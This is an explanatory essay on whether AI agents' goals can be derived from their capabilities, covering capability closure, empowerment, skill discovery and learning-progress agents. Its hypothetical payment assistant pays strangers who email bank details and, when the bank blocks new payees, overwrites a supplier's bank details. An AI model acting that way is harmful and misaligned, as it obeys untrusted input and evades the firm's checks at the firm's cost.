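# Capability-first and goal-first models of agency in AI: can goals be derived from what an agent is able to do?

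## Goals, capabilities and three ways of deriving one from the other

A model of agency explains why a system that can act does one thing rather than another. In artificial intelligence, such models usually include both goals, which are what the system is trying to achieve, and capabilities, which are what it is able to do. Goal-first models treat goals as basic, and capabilities matter as means to them. In capability-first models, the starting point is a list of what the system can do, and the aim is to derive its goals from that list.

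The goal-first view is much older in AI than the capability-first view. In the 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built the General Problem Solver, a program based on a method called means-ends analysis. According to *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems* (2025), the program compares its current state with a goal state, picks out the most significant difference, and selects an operator (an action available to it) that reduces that difference. If the operator's preconditions do not yet hold, making them hold becomes a sub-goal. Planning researchers still set up problems this way. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) defines a classical planning problem as a tuple ⟨F, O, I, G⟩, where F is the set of facts that may or may not hold, O the available operators, I the initial situation and G the goal. G is given as part of the problem, and the planner searches for a route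 to it without addressing where it came from.

The most direct statement of the rival view dates from March 2026. Cosimo Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, models an AI system as a set of capabilities plus rules for which of them, held together, yield further ones, and computes the system's capability closure: everything one gets by applying the rules until nothing new appears. Most of the paper concerns safety, but near the end Spera draws a more general moral. In classical AI, he writes, "the goal is the starting point and capability is the means". The closure inverts this, so that "capability is the starting point, and goals are what the closure reveals". (Spera works at a vendor, Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the method, so he has a commercial interest in the framework's appeal. Readers can check the mathematics regardless.)

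A lot hangs on the word "reveals", and pinning it down takes a few definitions.

### The terms

Researchers do not agree on what an AI agent is. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found that even the leading companies emphasize different things. OpenAI describes systems that accomplish tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic describes language models that direct their own processes and use of tools. This section uses a broad definition, in which an agent is a system that selects actions and thereby affects its environment. The environment is whatever lies outside the agent and acts on it or responds to it. A thermostat is an agent in this sense, and the room is its environment. The same example appears in *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook at artint.info.

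A policy is the rule that maps an agent's situation to its actions. The thermostat's policy might be to turn the heater on below 19 degrees and off above 21. A reward function scores states or actions, and researchers use one either to write a goal down or to train a system towards it. The thermostat's reward could be minus the gap between the room's temperature and 20 degrees, so that a room at 17 scores −3. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) points out that the numbers matter only through the preference ordering they induce, and that two quite different sets of numbers can induce the same ordering. Some ways of sorting policies into acceptable and unacceptable cannot be reproduced by any reward function that depends only on the latest state. A reward function is therefore a way of representing a goal rather than the goal itself.

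A goal is an outcome, or a ranking of outcomes, that organises an agent's behaviour. Abel and Ho give the example of running the Boston marathon. Someone with that goal draws up a training plan, eats well and turns up at the starting line. If she also wants to avoid injury, and learns that stretching helps, she starts to stretch. Unlike a habit, her behaviour adjusts to serve the outcome when the facts change. Animal psychologists test for this difference by letting a rat learn the way to water in a maze and then moving the water. If the rat, with minimal training, stops running to the old spot, they take that as evidence of a goal. If it keeps running there, the behaviour looks like habit.

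It is doubtful whether a thermostat has goals. The textbook section on artint.info credits it with a preference for a pleasant room, but also treats whether an agent has purposes at all as a modelling assumption. It may be useful to model a drug-sniffing dog as having purposes in one application, and a dog as part of the environment in another.

A capability, or ability, is something a system can do or bring about, whether or not it ever does. A thermostat with a strong enough heater can bring a room to 30 degrees, even if it always keeps the room around 20. An option set is narrower, containing only the outcomes the agent can choose among on a given occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) illustrates the difference with a tennis player. When she is standing at the service line with a racquet and ball, serving is one of her options. If she is miles from any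 court and has no equipment, there is still a good sense in which she can serve, but serving is no longer one of her options.

Machine-learning researchers want to be able to measure capabilities. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), for example, counts a capability as present in a model when the model's average score on some behaviour, over a range of queries and prompts, stays significantly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. It also separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which need training. This distinction matters for deriving goals from capabilities, because a list of capabilities drawn up from ordinary use will leave out the latent ones.

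Some definitions combine goals and capabilities. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines an agent as a policy that maps histories and goals to actions, and measures its capability by how far it falls short of an optimal agent at achieving goals up to a certain complexity. This measure of capability therefore depends on goals. Conversely, Lassiter and Bent describe goal-directed behaviour as the ability to form, understand and achieve objectives.

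A propensity is what a system tends to do when it has several options. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally contrasts this with a capability, which is what a system can do. A propensity need not be a goal, since a model may favour red objects over blue ones without arranging anything else it does around that preference.

### A payment assistant

A hypothetical software payment assistant can read invoices, edit the payee list and send payments. These capabilities combine into two more. It can pay a supplier by reading an invoice and sending the payment, and it can pay a stranger by first adding the stranger to the payee list. Both outcomes are reachable, meaning that some sequence of the assistant's available actions would produce each one.

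Suppose two copies of an agent have identical abilities, but one pays only suppliers and the other pays whoever emailed last. If a supplier's invoice arrives at nine o'clock and a stranger emails his bank details at five past, both copies have the same options. The first pays the invoice, while the second adds the stranger to the list of payees and sends him the money. If the supplier is the last to email on another morning, both copies pay the supplier, and an observer couldn't tell them apart.

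According to the textbook at artint.info, what an agent does depends on its prior knowledge, current stimuli, past experience, goals and abilities. If the copies share everything on that list except their goals, the difference in what they do must come from their goals. A goal-first theorist would describe the case this way, but the description is a little hasty, because "pays whoever emailed last" describes a policy, which may or may not have a goal behind it. Suppose the bank begins to reject payments to new payees. A copy that has the goal of getting money to the last person who wrote would look for another route, perhaps by overwriting the bank details of an established supplier. A copy that runs a fixed rule would keep sending payments that the bank rejects. As with the rat's maze, the firm cannot tell from the list of three capabilities which kind of copy it has bought.

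### Three claims in one sentence

The claim that goals can be derived from capabilities may be about what the word "goal" means, what an observer can infer from an agent's abilities, or where goals come from.

The definitional claim is that a goal is simply a reachable outcome. This is attractive because two people with the same list of capabilities and the same composition rules will compute the same set of goals, without having to guess at what goes on inside the system. The claim succeeds as an account of goals only if every goal is a reachable outcome and every reachable outcome is a goal.

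Mismatches between goals and reachable outcomes are easy to find. People train for marathons they will never be able to finish. Spera's own wording allows for such goals. He lists as a benefit of his framework that it eliminates failures in which "agents pursue structurally unreachable goals", and there could be no such failures if a goal were a reachable outcome by definition. An outcome can also be reachable without being a goal. Both copies of the payment assistant can pay a stranger, so on the definitional claim both have that goal, including the copy that has never paid a stranger and would not do so if asked. The word "goal" then no longer marks the difference between the two copies, which is the kind of difference people mostly use it to mark.

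Spera's companion paper on customer-service systems, *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (2026), suggests that the reachable set alone is not useful even to a business. It defines an "emergent commercial goal" as an outcome that two agents can reach together but neither can reach alone, that leaves the combination safe, and that has positive expected revenue. The revenue figure does not follow from the capabilities. Someone who cares about revenue has to supply it, so a value enters the model from outside, much as G does in a planning problem.

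A defender can reply that "goal" is a technical term here, and that a theorist may define a technical term however they like. That seems right, and the theorems still hold, but the definition limits what they are about. If "goal" means "reachable outcome", then a system's abilities determine its goals by definition, and a new ability can add new goals. Neither statement by itself implies anything about what the system will try to do, and it is easy to slip from the technical sense of "goal" to the ordinary one.

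The evidential claim holds that knowing what an agent can do tells us what it pursues. It grants that a goal is something over and above what the agent can reach, and makes no proposal about what "goal" means. In its strong form, the claim is that abilities are enough to identify an agent's goals, while the weak form says only that they make some goals more likely than others. The weak form is plausible because agents seldom have tools by accident. According to artint.info, the preferences of an agent are often those of its designer, and the designer normally chooses the tools as well. If a firm has given its assistant a way to edit the payee list, somebody there probably wanted payees edited, and the assistant may well have instructions to do so. This reasoning infers what the designer wanted from the agent's abilities, and then infers the agent's goals from what the designer wanted. It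 fails if the designer supplied a general-purpose set of tools, or if the system's behaviour has drifted from what the designer intended.

The evidential claim would be supported if systems with the same abilities also had the same pursuits, and weakened if their pursuits differed. The two payment assistants have the same abilities and different pursuits, but only by stipulation. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) studied real systems from six families of language models, which they made more or less prone to tendencies such as risk aversion and answering questions beyond their knowledge. They found that these tendencies predictably affected performance among systems with similar capability profiles, and that capabilities and propensities together predicted behaviour better than either did alone.

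This is evidence against the strong form but not the weak one, since capabilities did add to the prediction. However, the team wrote its propensity questions to be easy so that ability would not decide the answers, which also left capabilities little chance to affect the prediction. Also, a tendency to avoid risk is a propensity and may not reflect a goal.

Testing the claim on goals proper is harder because the tester needs an independent way to identify them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the assumptions under which behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal: full observability, an agent that pursues its goal optimally, perfect generalisation to new environments, and an observer free to design those environments. Agents built on language models are unlikely to meet these assumptions. *Goal-Directedness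 is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and denies that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. If that is correct, the evidential claim is doubtful because there is no fact for abilities to be evidence of, but the goal-first view would have much the same problem.

The causal claim is that having abilities produces goals. It could be true even if the other two claims were false. The natural way to test it is to give a system a new ability, without changing its instructions or training, and see whether it begins to pursue something it showed no sign of pursuing before. It would count against the claim if the system's pursuits stayed the same as its abilities grew, or if new pursuits traced back to an instruction or a round of training.

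Spera writes that when a new programming interface becomes available "new goals appear immediately". These goals are new entries in a recomputed closure, so they are derived in the definitional sense, although the wording sounds causal. artint.info comes a little closer to the causal sense by saying that an agent can sometimes acquire goals and preferences at run time, but it does not say that abilities produce them.

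When an agent's behaviour changes soon after it gains an ability, the ability may not have produced a new goal. Suppose the last-email copy starts out unable to edit the payee list, so it can pay only the suppliers already there, and it seems to work properly. In March the firm adds the editing tool, and in April money starts going to strangers. The rule "pay whoever emailed last" could explain the payments both before and after the change, and the tool may only have increased the number of people the rule applies to. The February records would help to decide. If the assistant was already paying whichever supplier had emailed most recently, ahead of others whose invoices were longer overdue, then it had the tendency before it had the tool. If it paid invoices by due date in February and turned to strangers only once it could edit the list, with nothing else changed in between, then the claim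 that the tool produced a new goal would be worth investigating.

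## The capability-first case: goals as the outcomes a set of capabilities can reach

In Spera's proposed model, each composition rule has a set of preconditions S and a set of effects T. A system that has every capability in S also has every capability in T. The capabilities and rules form a directed hypergraph, in which each capability is a node and each rule is a hyperedge, an arrow that can start from several nodes at once.

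An ordinary graph, in which every arrow runs from one node to one other, can't represent joint preconditions. The payment assistant must be able to both read invoices and send payments before it can pay a supplier. If each of these abilities had its own arrow to "pay a supplier", an assistant that could only read invoices would appear able to pay suppliers. One could add a node for "reads invoices and sends payments", but Spera objects that this would be a piece of logic rather than a real capability of the system.

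Joint preconditions seem to be common in practice. Spera found at least one in 42.6% of 900 recorded runs of multi-tool agents from two public datasets. An automated rule identified the dependencies, and he acknowledges that it may have over- or undercounted them.

### Computing what a system can reach

Let A be the set of capabilities a system starts with. Its closure, cl(A), is the smallest set containing A to which the rules can add nothing. One can compute it in rounds, starting from A and adding in each round the effects of every rule whose preconditions are all in the current set.

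The closure operator has three properties. It is extensive, which means that cl(A) contains A. It is monotone, which means that if B contains A, then cl(B) contains cl(A), so a system never loses one capability by gaining another. It is also idempotent, which means that cl(cl(A)) = cl(A), so applying it a second time changes nothing.

Spera's worked example is an assistant that books a trip to Paris. It starts with two capabilities, parsing the customer's request and retrieving the customer's profile. With eight rules, it reaches all 12 capabilities in five rounds.

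| Round | Preconditions that are now present | New capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parsing the request | Flight search (c3), hotel search (c4), visa check (c6) |
| 2 | Customer profile, flight search and hotel search | Price optimisation (c5) |
| 3 | Price optimisation and visa check, for the flight; price optimisation alone, for the hotel | Flight booking (c7), hotel booking (c8) |
| 4 | Both bookings, for the itinerary; the flight, for insurance; the hotel, for activities | Itinerary (c9), travel insurance (c10), local activities (c11) |
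| 5 | Both bookings and travel insurance | Discounted bundle (c12) |

Spera's algorithm uses counters to avoid checking every rule in every round. Each rule starts with a counter equal to its number of preconditions. The algorithm takes available capabilities from a queue one at a time and subtracts one from the counter of every rule that requires the capability. When a counter reaches zero, the rule fires and the algorithm adds any new effects to the queue. For example, the counter for price optimisation starts at three and reaches zero once the algorithm has processed the customer profile, flight search and hotel search capabilities.

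Suppose there are n capabilities and m rules, each with at most k preconditions. Each capability enters the queue at most once and each counter goes down at most k times, so Spera gives the running time as O(n + mk), meaning it grows at most in proportion to n + mk. The Paris trip takes 12 queue entries and 14 subtractions.

According to Spera's planning theorem, a plan for a goal g exists exactly when g is in the closure, cl(A). If g is in the closure, the rules that fired on the way to it, taken in order, form a plan, so no search is necessary. In the other direction, each step of a plan applies a rule whose preconditions the system already has, so everything the plan produces must be in the closure.

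This is much easier than classical planning because Spera assumes that capabilities persist. Once a system has derived a capability, nothing uses it up or takes it away. That is a strong assumption for a travel assistant. If the customer has €500, and the flight and the hotel cost €400 each, the assistant can book either one but not both. The closure still contains both bookings and the itinerary that requires them. The rules cannot distinguish being able to make either booking from being able to make both unless someone adds the budget to the model.

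The logic behind this framework is old. A rule such as "If the system can optimise prices and check visas, it can book a flight" is a Horn clause, an if-then statement with a single conclusion. Computing the closure is forward chaining, which means starting from known facts and applying the clauses until nothing new follows. Spera bases the planning theorem on a 1976 result about such clauses by Maarten van Emden and Robert Kowalski. In *Capability Safety as Datalog*, Spera (2026) then proves that the framework is exactly equivalent to propositional Datalog, the simplest fragment of a rule language for databases, and concludes that no new computational theory is necessary.

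The main novelty, then, is the interpretation. A database researcher would describe the closure as the set of facts that follow from other facts, and would not normally call them goals. In logic programming, a "goal" is the query that a user puts to the program. The word has much the same meaning in the planning theorem, because someone has to name g before they can use the theorem to determine whether a plan for it exists.

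### Emergent capabilities, near misses and closure gain

Spera also uses the closure to pick out some capabilities as more interesting than others, under the heading of "goal discovery".

An emergent capability is one that the system can reach from its starting set, but not by using only rules with a single precondition. The Paris assistant has seven, from price optimisation onwards. Flight search, hotel search and visa checking are not emergent, because parsing the request is enough to unlock them. Recommending local activities is one of the seven even though its own rule has only one precondition, because the route to it runs through price optimisation, whose rule has three.

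The near-miss frontier contains each capability that the system lacks and that is the only missing precondition of some rule. Suppose the assistant can parse requests but has no access to customer profiles. Its closure then contains parsing, the two searches and the visa check. The customer profile is on the frontier because it is the only precondition that price optimisation lacks. Price optimisation, flight booking and hotel booking are also on the frontier, because adding any one of them would trigger at least one further rule.

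Closure gain measures how much a new capability v would add to the closure, counting v itself: γ(v, A) = |cl(A ∪ {v})| − |cl(A)|, where the vertical bars give the size of a set. Adding profiles to the assistant that lacks them would have a gain of 8, because the total would rise from 4 to 12. Adding price optimisation directly would have a gain of 7, while flight booking and hotel booking would each have a gain of 2.

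### The case for starting from capabilities

Spera argues that goals derived from the closure have three advantages over goals given to the system from outside: they are attainable, people can inspect them, and they change when the system's tools change.

Attainable goals are appealing because a planner that starts from a goal someone wrote down may spend a long time trying to achieve something impossible. An agent that chooses only from its closure can't make this mistake, provided that the rules are accurate and nothing runs out. However, Spera claims that every goal his method discovers is derivable from the starting capabilities, and this is false by his own definitions. His list of discovered goals includes the near-miss frontier, whose members are outside the closure. For the assistant without profiles, the customer profile is a discovered goal, but no rule derives it.

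The argument from inspection is better. For each emergent capability, the algorithm can provide a derivation certificate, which is the sequence of rules that leads to it. The certificate for the discounted bundle needs only six rules, so a person can check it by hand. This makes mistakes easy to catch. Spera's *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* works out by hand what a billing agent can reach, but omits applying a credit to an account, even though the agent meets the only two listed preconditions, reading billing history and checking eligibility for credits. A certificate shows how the system could produce an outcome but doesn't explain why the system would do so.

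Suppose the visa-checking service goes down. Someone removes visa checking from the effects of the first rule and recomputes what the assistant can do. The assistant loses five capabilities: the visa check, flight booking, the itinerary, insurance and the bundle. It can still book a hotel and recommend activities. Nobody has to revise a list of goals, which is convenient in a system whose tools change every week.

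The update has to include the rules, though. *Safety as Computation* (Spera, 2026) handles capabilities that a system loses partway through a session by removing them from the starting set and computing the closure again. This works for the customer profile, which the Paris assistant starts with. But visa checking was never in the starting set, so recomputing from c1 and c2 with the old rules derives it again and returns all 12 capabilities.

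These advantages all concern keeping an accurate list of possible outcomes. An agent with 12 possible outcomes still has to choose what to do, and closure gain is the part of the framework that comes closest to guiding that choice.

### Diminishing returns

An agent, or the firm that equips it, could always acquire whichever capability has the largest closure gain. Computer scientists call a method like this greedy, since it takes the best immediate option without considering what comes later. Spera claims that for any fixed number of acquisitions, the greedy method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest gain that anyone could achieve with that number. If this were right, an agent could choose its acquisitions sensibly without a goal of any kind, except perhaps the goal of being able to do more. (The idea of valuing options for their own sake has a longer history outside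 Spera's work.)

The 63% figure comes from a 1978 theorem by George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher, and the theorem requires diminishing returns. Let f(B) be the gain from acquiring a whole set of capabilities B. The function f has diminishing returns, or is submodular, if adding v to a small set always helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one:

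f(B ∪ {v}) − f(B) ≥ f(B′ ∪ {v}) − f(B′), whenever B ⊆ B′ and v is not in B′.

Spera's Paris example contradicts his claim that closure gain always satisfies this condition. Starting from nothing, c1 alone yields 4 capabilities and c2, the customer profile, alone yields 1. Together they yield 12, so c2 adds 8 capabilities when c1 is already present. If returns diminished, it could add at most 1.

This happens because when a rule needs two capabilities, acquiring one makes the other more valuable. Even the example behind Spera's main theorem, about combining agents that are safe on their own, shows this with only three capabilities, two of which jointly unlock the third. Each of the two is worth 1 by itself, but together they are worth 3.

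The proof infers diminishing returns from the fact that the closure operator is extensive, monotone and idempotent, and cites a textbook theorem about rank functions. The operator in the Paris example has all three properties, so the inference must be invalid. The mistake probably comes from confusing the rank of a set with the size of its closure, which is what Spera's f measures. Vectors illustrate the difference. A new vector adds at most one dimension to the space that the existing vectors span, and adds none if it already lies in that space, so dimension, which is a rank, has diminishing returns. But the number of points in the space, which is the size of the closure, can grow faster and faster. In arithmetic with only 0 and 1, one nonzero vector spans 2 points, two independent vectors span 4, and three span 8.

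The theorem would be true if every rule had a single precondition. The closure of a set would then be the union of what each member reaches separately, and overlap could only reduce what a new capability adds. So the greedy guarantee holds for ordinary capability graphs, which Spera introduced hypergraphs to replace.

Spera keeps the claim in the second version of his paper, dated 19 March 2026, as Theorem 8.4, with the greedy guarantee as Corollary 8.5. He repeats the claim in *Safety as Computation* and relies on the same 63% guarantee to choose which answers a dialogue system should fetch in advance.

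Increasing returns do not always make the greedy method fail. If the Paris assistant starts with no capabilities and may acquire two, the greedy method picks c1, with a gain of 4, and then c2, with a gain of 8. The total gain of 12 is the highest possible.

However, the greedy method can fall far short of Spera's guarantee. Suppose a firm can buy two add-ons for a payment assistant. A currency converter also enables currency reports, so it is worth 2. A calendar also enables reminders, so it is worth 2 as well. A bank login and a signing key are each worth only 1 alone, for themselves, but together they unlock 100 banking functions. The greedy method picks the converter and then the calendar, for a total gain of 4. The login and the key would have gained 102, so under the guarantee the greedy method should have gained at least 64. If the pair unlocked a million functions, the greedy method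 would still make the same choices, so there is no percentage of the best possible gain, however low, that it always achieves.

The near-miss frontier does not help here either. Two of the banking rule's preconditions are unmet, so the rule puts neither the login nor the key on the frontier, while the converter and the calendar are both on it. The example also contradicts Spera's lemma that every safe acquisition of a new capability starts from the frontier, because buying the login first is possible and nothing in the example is unsafe.

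Looking further ahead only partly solves this problem. A method that evaluated pairs of purchases would find the login and the key, but it would miss a set of three capabilities that are useless until the system has them all. *Capability-Gated Planning* (Hassoon and Dredze, 2026) proves a similar result about choosing scientific experiments. In the paper's setting, an investigator wants to discover a hidden yes-or-no fact. A weak test, which is right slightly more often than chance, is always available. A perfect test becomes available only after a series of steps, such as building and calibrating an instrument, that reveal nothing by themselves.

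A planner that scores each action by the information it could produce within d steps gives a score of zero to starting a chain of d + 1 steps, so it keeps repeating the weak test. The weaker the test, the more repetitions the planner needs to become confident, while the cost of building the instrument stays the same. So for every fixed d, there are cases in which the planner's costs exceed the minimum by an arbitrarily large factor. Hassoon and Dredze note that they designed these cases to be difficult and have not shown that deep chains are common in real science. The same caution applies to the bank login and the key. The high rate of joint preconditions in Spera's data makes increasing returns likely in real systems, but it doesn't show how often a greedy choice would be a serious mistake.

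Hassoon and Dredze's own planner does better because it starts from the investigator's question. It estimates the remaining cost of reaching a confident answer, including the cost of acquiring any capabilities the investigator still lacks. An instrument's value then depends on how much it helps answer the question. This is the kind of means-ends reasoning that Spera's inversion is supposed to replace. A defender of the inversion could rightly say that "reach as much as possible" is also a target, and that an agent with unlimited computing power could pursue it without the greedy shortcut, but somebody would still have had to choose that target.

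### Which reachable outcomes are goals?

The payment assistant's closure contains paying a supplier and paying a stranger. Both outcomes are emergent in Spera's sense, and each has a derivation certificate with only one rule.

A calculation that uses only the structure of the capabilities and rules can't identify paying the supplier as the real goal. If we swap "read invoices" with "edit the payee list", and "pay a supplier" with "pay a stranger", the hypergraph's structure stays the same, so any formula that picks out one payment must also pick out the other. In a less symmetrical system, a formula could rank one outcome higher, for example because it makes more other outcomes reachable. But a harmful outcome can do that too, so the ranking wouldn't show that the outcome is the goal.

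Preferring the supplier requires using the labels, and knowing which labels matter requires knowing what somebody wants. *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* supplies this preference by requiring positive expected revenue. The paper's main example is a telephone company's system that can upgrade a customer's service once it can both query the catalogue of plans and verify the customer's eligibility. Suppose it could also move the customer to a cheaper plan, with the same two preconditions. The upgrade and the downgrade would occupy the same position in the hypergraph, but the upgrade would be a commercial goal and the downgrade probably would not. A consumer group might instead count the downgrade as a goal and exclude the upgrade.

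The paper also contains what Spera calls a Safety-Value Duality theorem, which states that certifying safety and discovering commercial goals are the same computation. The proof shows that one run of the closure algorithm can both check for forbidden outcomes and list the permitted ones. That run does not use revenue. The theorem measures value by the number of permitted capabilities, so an upgrade and a downgrade each count as one.

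In the same paper, Spera estimates that the approach would be worth $20.7 million a year to a telephone company. Spera, who has a commercial interest in the method, presents this figure as a projection, and it is not based on measurements from a working system.

Human goals can also enter the composition rules. Spera's *Safety as Computation* extracts rules automatically from MultiWOZ 2.2, a collection of more than 10,000 conversations between people about services such as hotels, trains and restaurants. The procedure keeps a rule if the outcome followed within three turns in at least 75% of the cases where the rule's preconditions were present. The rule for booking a hotel has five preconditions: a list of candidate hotels, the hotel's name, the day, the number of people and the length of the stay.

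A customer who has supplied all those details usually wants a room, so the 75% threshold partly measures what customers wanted. If half of them had been comparing options and had stopped before booking, the rule would have fallen below the threshold. Hotel booking would then have dropped out of the closure, even though the system could have booked a room just as easily. A closure built from rules like this contains what tends to happen rather than what can happen. Any goals that seem to emerge from it may therefore come from the people whose behavior the rules describe.

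### The closure as a bound

Spera could drop the word "goal" and keep much of what is useful in the framework. The closure bounds what an agent can bring about, whatever it is pursuing. If the firm removes the assistant's ability to edit the payee list, paying a stranger is no longer in the closure. To rule out payments to strangers, the firm then does not need to know whether it bought the copy that pays only suppliers or the copy that pays whoever emailed last. This is a good reason to compute closures, especially since an agent's goals are so hard to discover directly.

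Such a bound limits what an agent can achieve, but the agent can still attempt things outside it. The copy that wants to pay strangers may keep trying after it loses the editing tool, and a failed attempt can still cause trouble. The bound also excludes little if the agent is versatile enough. For example, if an agent can write and run its own code, a realistic closure would include much of what anyone can do with a computer.

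The bound also depends on the lists of capabilities and rules being complete. Spera's *Safety as Computation* makes its safety guarantees conditional on a Completeness Assumption, under which every capability that the system activates in answering a question belongs to the closure computed for that question. If a capability or a rule is missing, the closure may be too small, and the system may do something that the firm believed impossible. Ignoring budgets makes the closure too large, as with the €500 trip. An overestimate only makes a bound less informative, but it undermines the claim that every derived goal is attainable. An analyst should therefore include doubtful rules when computing a bound but leave them out when listing attainable goals.

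## Agents designed to take their goals from their abilities

Closure gain can rank the capabilities an agent might acquire, but nothing in Spera's framework makes an agent acquire them. Other researchers have built agents that act on a measure of their own abilities. These agents receive no task and generate aims from what they can do, or from what they are getting better at doing. Because people wrote the programs, we can check how much of an aim came from the agent's abilities and how much from the designer.

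### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed the best-known measure of this kind, empowerment, in 2005. It attempts to quantify how prepared an agent is. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce the idea with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared.

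The number is a channel capacity, which in communications engineering is the most information that a sender can reliably get through a channel. Here the agent's actions are the message sent, and what its sensors register some steps later is the message received. The empowerment of a state s is

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s),

where A is a sequence of actions, S′ is the later observation, and p(a) is the probability of choosing each sequence. I is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the observation. No goal appears in the formula, as Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) point out in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. The probabilities are only a device for scoring the state, and the agent does not have to act on them.

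When the effect of each action is certain, the formula reduces to counting distinguishable states. According to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), perfect control over N such states gives log₂ N bits, and no control gives zero.

Take an agent on a grid of five cells by five. It can move up, down, left or right, or stay, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. From the centre it can reach 5 cells in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a corner two of the moves hit walls, so it can reach only 3 cells, which gives 1.58 bits. (If it chose all five actions equally often in the corner, it would stay put three times in five, and the information would be only 1.37 bits. The maximisation corrects for this by making the three outcomes equally likely.)

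An agent that always moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest empowerment will therefore leave the corner. With one-step empowerment, it stops at the first cell that does not touch a wall, since all nine interior cells have an empowerment of 2.32 bits. With two-step empowerment, it goes to the centre, the only cell from which it can reach 13 cells in two steps.

The agent goes to the centre because of what it can do, not because anyone told it to. If it could move only left and right, it would instead go from the top-left corner to the middle of the top row and stop there.

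The agent's goals also depend on the designer's choice of horizon and sensors. With a horizon of eight steps, the agent can reach all 25 cells from anywhere on the grid, so it has no reason to leave the corner. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) describes a robot that can push a box but cannot sense where the box is, so pushing it adds nothing to the robot's empowerment. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the formula includes a sensor that "selects the components the agent seeks to control". If the grid agent's sensor registered only its column, it would head for the middle column and ignore the rows, even though it could move up and down. Salge and colleagues call empowerment task-independent but acknowledge that choices about how to apply it can change the result.

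### Skills without a reward

Empowerment gives an agent a reason to prefer some states to others, but no reason to use the options available in them. Skill discovery trains an agent to do many different things. The standard method comes from *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018).

Before each attempt, the training program draws a number, say from 1 to 8, and gives it to the agent's policy. A second network takes the states the agent visits and predicts the number. The agent's reward is log₂ q − log₂ (1/8), where q is the probability that the second network assigns to the right number. The reward is zero if q is 1/8, which is chance level, and 3 bits if q is 1. The agent can earn this reward only by behaving recognisably differently for each number. The method also favours policies that do this with actions that are as random as possible.

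Eysenbach and colleagues found that this produced walking and jumping in simulated robots. On several standard benchmarks, one of the learned skills solved the task although the agent had never received the task's reward. *Harnessing Distribution Ratio Estimators for Learning Agents with Quality and Diversity* (2020) reports a similar result for two simulated robots, Hopper and Walker. Hopping and walking emerged even though the reward was zero at every step and the group of policies was trained only to differ from one another.

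These results are impressive, but the robots' bodies were built for hopping and walking. The standard versions of both tasks also end an attempt when the robot falls over. If that rule applied here, it helped the robots learn to stay upright.

The method also does not identify walking as the skill worth having. Someone has to reintroduce the benchmark's reward to find out which skill solves the benchmark.

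Another reason to hesitate before calling the skills goals is that a skill's number has no content until training gives it some. Swapping the numbers 3 and 7 throughout training would change nothing of interest. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues contrast this with a person who already has a goal and uses a machine to pursue it. If someone rewired the machine so that every goal led to the wrong outcome, the person would never get what they wanted. The mutual information would be unchanged, because an observer could still work out the person's goal from what happened. The person can fail in this way because they had the goal before the behaviour. The agent has no prior idea of skill 3 that its behaviour could fall short of, so its discovered skills are closer to a list of capabilities than a list of goals.

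### Choosing goals by learning progress

Autotelic agents do have goals they can fail at. They set themselves a goal, try to achieve it, and then choose another. Cédric Colas and colleagues surveyed such agents in 2022. Many of these agents choose goals by learning progress, which is how much their ability to achieve a goal is improving with practice. Forestier, Portelas and colleagues developed one version of this method in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (2017). According to *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025), the method has enabled physical robots to learn to use tools in a few dozen hours.

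The agent samples a goal, attempts it and records whether it succeeded. A learning algorithm then updates the agent's policy. For each goal, the agent calculates its learning progress, which is the absolute difference between its current estimated success rate and an earlier estimate. It then repeats the loop, sampling a fixed share of goals at random and the rest in proportion to learning progress.

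Here is how an imaginary robot would choose if 20% of its draws were random.

| Goal | Earlier success rate | Current success rate | Learning progress | Chance of being sampled next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cup | 95% | 95% | 0 | 5% |
| Stack two blocks | 20% | 50% | 0.30 | 65% |
| Open a drawer | 60% | 50% | 0.10 | 25% |
| Lift the table | 0% | 0% | 0 | 5% |

The robot mostly practises stacking. It spends some time on the drawer because its performance there is getting worse, and the absolute difference counts forgetting as well as improvement. It rarely tries the cup, which it has mastered, or the table, which is too heavy for it. Once it can stack blocks reliably, its progress on stacking will fall to zero and it will move on.

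The robot's current capabilities would not be enough to predict this choice. A second robot that also succeeds at stacking blocks half the time, but has been stuck at that rate for weeks, would choose something else.

Gaven and colleagues built a system of this kind around a small language model, Flan-T5, with 248 million parameters. They tested it in Little-Zoo, a text game in which the agent picks up objects and combines them. The agent needs water to grow plants, plants to grow herbivores and herbivores to grow carnivores. A goal consists of an instruction and a starting scene, so "grow lion" is impossible if the scene contains no water. The main experiment used a sample of 25,000 goals from a total of about 20 million. Of the sample, 80% were impossible, 16% involved grasping an object, 3.2% growing a plant, 0.7% growing a herbivore and 0.1%, or about 25 goals, growing a carnivore.

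Learning progress is difficult to measure across so many goals. Testing the agent on every goal at regular intervals takes too long. Recording results only for the goals it has practised misses progress on related goals, as when learning to grow one plant helps the agent grow others. MAGELLAN trains a copy of the agent's language model to predict the chance of success from the text of the goal, so a result on one goal changes the estimates for similar goals. It also stores old versions of the predictor and estimates learning progress as the difference between the current and old predictions.

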